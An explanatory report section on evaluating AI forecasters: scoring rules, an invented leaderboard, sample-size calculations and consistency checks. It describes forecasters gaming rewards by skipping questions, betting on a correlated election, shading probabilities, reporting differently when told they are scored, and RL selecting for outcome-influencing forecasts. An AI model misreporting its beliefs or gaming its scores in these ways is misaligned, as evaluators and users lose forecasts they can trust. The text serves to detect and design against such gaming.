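The method requires that an accurate forecast exist, but the forecast can influence outcomes in ways other than through a list of responses. The evaluator needs at least two outcomes for every response that occurs, and all of these outcomes must follow the same forecast. This is feasible for daily traffic or large numbers of similar loans, but impossible for a single election. Because all self-consistent forecasts get the same expected penalty of zero, the forecaster no longer gains from a more predictable future, but it also has no reason to prefer a forecast that avoids a bank run to one that causes it.

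Competition between forecasters can cancel the same term. Boeken and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hudson in which several forecasters play a zero-sum game. If two forecasters predict the same event and each gets the difference between their Brier scores, the event's unpredictability adds the same amount to both scores, so the subtraction removes it.

### Live outcomes and past data

All these results describe what an ideal forecaster would gain if it knew how people respond to its reports. Oesterheld, Boeken, Chen and their colleagues support them with proofs and, in some cases, simulations on artificial data. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, have agents learn under scoring rules designed for decisions, but only in simulation. None of this work measures whether a deployed AI forecaster has learned to exploit its influence.

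Whether the system could learn this depends on how the developer trains it. Suppose the developer repeatedly publishes forecasts, records how often the events happen, and fits the model to those frequencies. In the crowdfunding example, a model that starts at 0% moves to 30%, then 45%, 52.5% and 56.3%, and approaches 60%. Each round treats the recorded outcomes as fixed, so training never rewards the model for having changed them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this kind settle on self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. The starting forecast determines which one the model reaches. In the bank example, a model that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends at 90%.

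Conditional forecasts can shorten this process. Boeken and colleagues prove that one round of fitting is enough if the forecast affects the outcome only through the listed responses, each response occurs at least sometimes, there is sufficient data, and the model can represent the true probabilities.

Reinforcement learning on live forecasts can train a model to influence outcomes. Suppose a campaign is almost certain to succeed if its published forecast is 100%, but less likely to succeed if the forecast is 60%. If the developer publishes 100% for some campaigns and 60% for others, then rewards each forecast according to its Brier score, the forecasts of 100% will receive higher rewards on average. Training will make them more common, even if the model has no representation of how they affect the campaigns. A developer who gives several versions of a system their own audiences and keeps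 the version with the best score will also select for influence.

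## Testing an evaluation for distorted incentives

Before launching an evaluation, an evaluator can look for distorted incentives by working out which forecasts the rules reward. After the results are in, the evaluator can check whether systems gave such forecasts. The first check takes less work and is more conclusive because it needs only the rules and some assumed beliefs.

### Finding the best report

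The evaluator first writes the whole reward as a function of the reports and the outcomes, including everything that happens after scoring, such as averaging, eligibility limits, prizes and the treatment of missing answers. The function should come from the code that will run, because small details can reverse an incentive. When Turtel and colleagues compared training rewards, they gave unreadable answers 0 under the spherical rule but −1 under the Brier reward. Zero is the worst possible spherical score, but under the Brier reward it would have rewarded an unreadable answer as much as a perfect forecast.

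Next, for each belief p from 1% to 99%, the evaluator tries every report from 0 to 100%, and also "no answer" if the rules allow it, and calculates

expected reward = p × (reward if the event happens) + (1 − p) × (reward if it doesn't)

If an evaluation rewards honest forecasts, a graph of the best report against the forecaster's belief is a straight diagonal line. The evaluator should also note how much higher the expected score is for the best report than for the honest one, since a large distortion may gain the forecaster very little.

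If the reward depends on other questions or on rivals, the evaluator can estimate the expected reward by drawing outcomes from the assumed beliefs thousands of times and averaging the rewards. The evaluator should test every candidate report on the same simulated outcomes, so that none scores higher just because its outcomes were luckier. The first search can assume that rivals report honestly, but the evaluator should then repeat it with rivals who also choose the reports that maximize their own expected reward.

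An evaluator who changes one report at a time can miss a gain that comes from changing many together. The evaluator should therefore also enter some simple forecasters that have no more information than an honest forecaster, and check whether any of them outranks it.

### Six entrants on an invented leaderboard

Suppose twelve developers each enter one AI system on a leaderboard with 200 yes/no questions. A system may leave out any question, and its score is its average Brier score on the rest. The organizer disqualifies systems with an ECE above 0.05, calculated in ten equal bins, and pays $4,000 to each of the top three.

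For the test, assume that the events are independent and that 40 of them have a true probability of 10%, 40 of 30%, and so on for 50%, 70% and 90%. The honest entrant knows these probabilities and reports them. The others are:

- a constant forecaster, which reports 50% every time
- a copier of a crowd that can't tell 10% from 30% or 70% from 90%, so it reports 20%, 50% or 80%
- an extremiser, which moves each honest report 10 points away from 50% but leaves reports of 50% alone
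- a hedger, which moves the same reports 10 points towards 50%
- a skipper, which answers honestly but only when the probability is 10% or 90%

The last column of the table shows the scores if the organizer fills in 50% for every missing answer.

| Entrant | Expected Brier score | Chance of passing the ECE limit | Expected Brier score, gaps filled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 0.170 | 58% | 0.170 |
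| Constant | 0.250 | 93% | 0.250 |
| Copier | 0.178 | 77% | 0.178 |
| Extremiser | 0.178 | 4% | 0.178 |
| Hedger | 0.178 | 3% | 0.178 |
| Skipper | 0.090 | 83% | 0.186 |

The entrant that skips questions almost always has a better average than the honest entrant. This is because, as the search for the best report shows, a system with an average of 0.17 should skip every question on which it puts the probability between 22% and 78%.

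The ECE limit disqualifies the honest entrant 42% of the time by chance alone. The copier and the constant forecaster pass more often because they use fewer bins. The limit catches the extremiser and the hedger, but the Brier score already penalizes both.

The prize needs a separate test with related questions. Suppose the organizer has filled the gaps and dropped the ECE limit, and the 40 even-odds questions all depend on one election. Half of them resolve "yes" if candidate A wins, and the other half if A loses. Eleven systems report honestly. The twelfth copies their reports on the other questions but answers these 40 as if A were certain to win. Its average Brier score is 0.05 better than the others' if A wins and 0.15 worse if A loses. It wins a prize half the time, so its expected winnings are $2,000. If it had reported honestly, all twelve systems would have tied for the three prizes,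 and its expected winnings would have been $1,000.

### Redesigning the leaderboard

The table and the election test suggest four changes. The organizer should:

1. make every question compulsory and fill in 50% for missing answers
2. publish the ECE, with the range that luck alone would produce, but not use it to disqualify anyone
3. accept one system per developer
4. divide the $12,000 in proportion to the chances of winning in the ELF lottery, so that each system receives $1,000 × (1 + its average score − the average of the others' scores), where the score is one minus the Brier score

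Under the new payments, the system that bets on candidate A receives $1,050 if A wins and $850 if A loses. Its expected payment is $950, compared with $1,000 for an honest report, so it no longer gains by betting.

The drawback is that the honest entrant can expect to earn only about $8 more than the copier, which may not cover the cost of finding better information. The organizer could triple the score differences in the formula, but a system that scored more than a third of a point below the others would then owe money. Setting a minimum payment of zero would protect that system from part of its losses, which would restore some incentive to gamble.

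### Rescoring the forecasts

After the results are in, the evaluator can score the same forecasts by a second proper rule, ideally one that is sensitive to distortions the first may have caused. Suppose a faulty cap on the log score has led a system to report 0% whenever it believes 2%. The Brier score would barely change, since each false report worsens the expected score by only 0.0004. The uncapped log score is a better check here, because if the system reports 0% for 100 independent events that each have a 2% chance, there is an 87% chance that at least one happens and makes the score infinitely bad.

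A different ranking under the second rule doesn't prove that anyone misreported. The models that Turtel and colleagues trained on different proper rules ranked differently under the Brier and log scores, and some of those differences could have arisen by chance. To estimate how much the results could vary by chance, they drew 2,000 random samples of questions from the test set, with replacement, and recalculated the scores each time. They kept the five forecasts for each question together because all five depend on the same outcome.

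Wrongly recorded outcomes can also make a hedger look better under the log score, so the evaluator should check the records before treating a better log score as a sign of honesty.

A new test period can expose bets on a cause that affects many questions, such as an election, but only if the evaluator changes the dates of both the forecasts and the outcomes. Otherwise the same election could affect both periods. Paleka and colleagues also point to the practice in finance of reporting how much returns vary as well as their average.

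The new questions should concern events that haven't happened yet. Tests on past events can leak answers even when the evaluator limits the system to old information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the Covid pandemic. If a system knows some of the outcomes, its confidence will seem justified.

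### How many questions it takes

Small distortions are hard to see in any of these tests. Suppose a system correctly believes that an event has a 70% chance and reports 75%. Compared with an honest report, its Brier score is 0.0275 better if the event happens and 0.0725 worse if it doesn't. The average loss is 0.0025, but the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.0458. Over n independent questions, the loss equals two standard errors when

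0.0025 = 2 × 0.0458/√n

which gives n of about 1,340. The calibration gap is easier to detect. The system reports 75% and the event happens 70% of the time, so the gap is 0.05, and a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.458:

0.05 = 2 × 0.458/√n

This gives about 340 questions. In general, if a report is off by d, the Brier test needs 16p(1 − p)/d² questions and the calibration test needs 4p(1 − p)/d², so halving d quadruples both numbers.

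These figures are optimistic. With exactly that many questions, an evaluator would miss the distortion by chance about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many. The 340 questions must all be ones on which the system reported about 75%. The Brier test also requires the evaluator to score honest reports on the same questions. An evaluator who knows only that an honest system should average 0.21 needs about 33,600 questions, because the luck shared by both sets of reports no longer cancels out.

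Related questions usually increase the number of questions needed further. If the questions come in groups of ten and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the evaluator must multiply the number by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The calibration test then needs about 940 questions and the Brier test about 3,760.

### Strategy or honest overconfidence

Even a clear calibration gap doesn't show what caused it. Suppose two systems report 75% for events that happen 70% of the time. One believes 70% and adds five percentage points to improve its reward, while the other believes 75%. Both give the same reports for events with the same true probability, so collecting more outcomes can't tell them apart. The difference matters to a developer because changing the reward may fix the first system but not the second.

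Economists have the same difficulty with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American survey that collects predictions of inflation, growth and other economic figures. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, found that the forecasters react too strongly to their own new information and too weakly to information that everyone has, such as the average forecast from the previous survey. They attribute this to forecasters wanting to stand out from competitors. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2024), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, concluded from the same survey that the forecasters trust their private information too much.

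Gemmi and Valchev support their explanation with forecasts made under different incentives. The US Federal Reserve prepares forecasts of the same figures for internal use and publishes them only after five years. These forecasts showed no sign of either bias. This supports the strategic explanation but doesn't prove it, since the Federal Reserve's staff may also differ from private forecasters in skill and resources.

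The survey is anonymous, but Gemmi and Valchev argue that its participants also answer public surveys and, for convenience, submit the same numbers to both. Hiding names is therefore not enough to keep the incentive to stand out from affecting what they report.

### Comparing scored and unscored reports

An evaluator can run a controlled experiment on an AI system by asking it the same questions in separate sessions, telling it in one session that its answers will be scored and in the other that they won't. A consistent difference between the probabilities it reports shows that the system responds to being scored.

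Comparing reports takes far fewer questions than waiting for outcomes. If each report varies randomly from session to session with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between two reports has a standard deviation of about 14 points. An average shift of 5 points then equals two standard errors after only 32 questions, and none of them needs to have resolved.

The experiment alone doesn't show which of the two reports is closer to the belief. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) solved this problem for human subjects by asking about events with known probabilities. A computer chose a red or a blue urn at random, and subjects who knew the odds reported the chance that the urn was red. Their chance of winning an $8 prize was one minus the Brier score, as with the fixed bonus described earlier.

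Subjects who saw the exact chances of winning misreported more often than those who didn't, usually by moving towards 50%. This may be because a small misreport barely lowers the overall chance of winning. If the chance of red is 80%, reporting 70% instead lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red and raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. The overall chance falls only from 84% to 83%, so a subject who wants to reduce the risk of a bad result, or who misjudges the combined odds, may well choose 70%. In the working-paper version, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), the error rate with full information was above 40%, and only 15% of subjects were consistently truthful.

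An evaluator can give a language model similar questions about dice or urns, some with the scoring rule in the prompt and some without it. If the model reports 80% without the rule and 70% with it, the rule has moved the report away from a probability that the model could evidently calculate. Undistorted answers about urns are weaker evidence about election forecasts, where the model has to form its own estimate and may reason differently.

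The comparison can also miss distortion learned in training, because a model trained on a distorted reward may give distorted reports in both sessions. To look for this, the developer can train two copies on the same data under different rewards and compare their forecasts, or compare the model's forecasts before and after training. Even then, the forecasts may differ because the two models learned different things about the world.

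A forecaster that wants a particular outcome needs a different test. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) proposes one for people. Suppose a candidate's supporter reports the chance that the candidate will win and is rewarded for accuracy with a lottery for a prize. The experimenter then offers the supporter a choice of two coin tosses. The first gives either both the prize and a donation to the campaign, or neither. The second gives exactly one of them. Under Tsakas's assumptions, choosing the first toss shows that the supporter reported a higher chance than they believed, choosing the second shows that they reported a lower one, and indifference shows that they reported honestly. Applying this test to an AI system would require evidence that its choices between such lotteries reflect stable preferences.

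### Checking logical consistency

The evaluator can also test forecasts against each other without waiting for outcomes. If exactly one of two candidates will win and a system gives each a 60% chance, at least one forecast is wrong. Someone could sell the system a 60-cent bet on each candidate, pay out $1 on the winner, and make a certain profit of 20 cents.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure and applies it to ten rules of probability. The measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a simple market based on the log score. If a system gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the guaranteed profit is about 0.01, the paper's threshold for failure. If it gives them 89% and 1%, the total is also 10 points away from 100%, but the profit is almost six times as large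 because the log score is more sensitive near 0 and 100%. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of the checks on an event and its opposite.

They also tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. The next table shows correlations between inconsistency and the Brier score across the models they tested, so a positive number means that more inconsistent models also tended to forecast worse. The conditional check compares the chance that two events both happen with the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. The last row uses error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

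| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well, but all ten checks together predicted it only slightly better than the exam did. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few models and that stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Easy checks may not separate models at all, since most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two simple measures of consistency.

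Consistency checks can catch some kinds of misreporting. Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a system exaggerates by squaring the odds of each. Its reports become 50%, 15.5% and 5.9%, which add up to 71% instead of 100%. Other distortions pass every check. A system that answered all questions as if candidate A were certain to win would be consistent, because all its forecasts would follow from the same assumption.

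A system can also pass consistency checks without using any information about the events it forecasts. Paleka and colleagues note that reporting 50% for everything satisfies three of their ten rules. A system that treats every basic event as an independent coin toss, and so reports 25% for two of them together, would satisfy all ten. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to agree with each other. It became more consistent on the rules it adjusted for, but neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved. They warn that training a model to be consistent could likewise raise its consistency score without making its forecasts more accurate.

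More recent results also show that more consistent forecasts are not always more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to reconcile forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on related questions. Asking a language model with no special training to reconcile them removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4% worse. Moving the forecasts to a nearby consistent set also removed every inconsistency and improved the score by 2.8%. The paper's own method, which used a model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast, left some inconsistencies but improved the score by 9.3%, or by only 2.7% when the reasoning was withheld. The larger gain therefore seems to come from combining evidence across questions.

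Training for accuracy doesn't guarantee consistent forecasts. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning on forecasting questions reduced violations on most consistency checks but increased them by 46% on the check that compares forecasts for an event and its opposite.

An evaluator should use failed consistency checks to find forecasts that need a closer look, and shouldn't reward systems for passing. It can keep the checks informative by choosing the related questions at random for each test and asking each one in a separate session, so that a system can't adjust its answers to match. Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second AI system search for the questions on which the forecaster is most likely to contradict itself.
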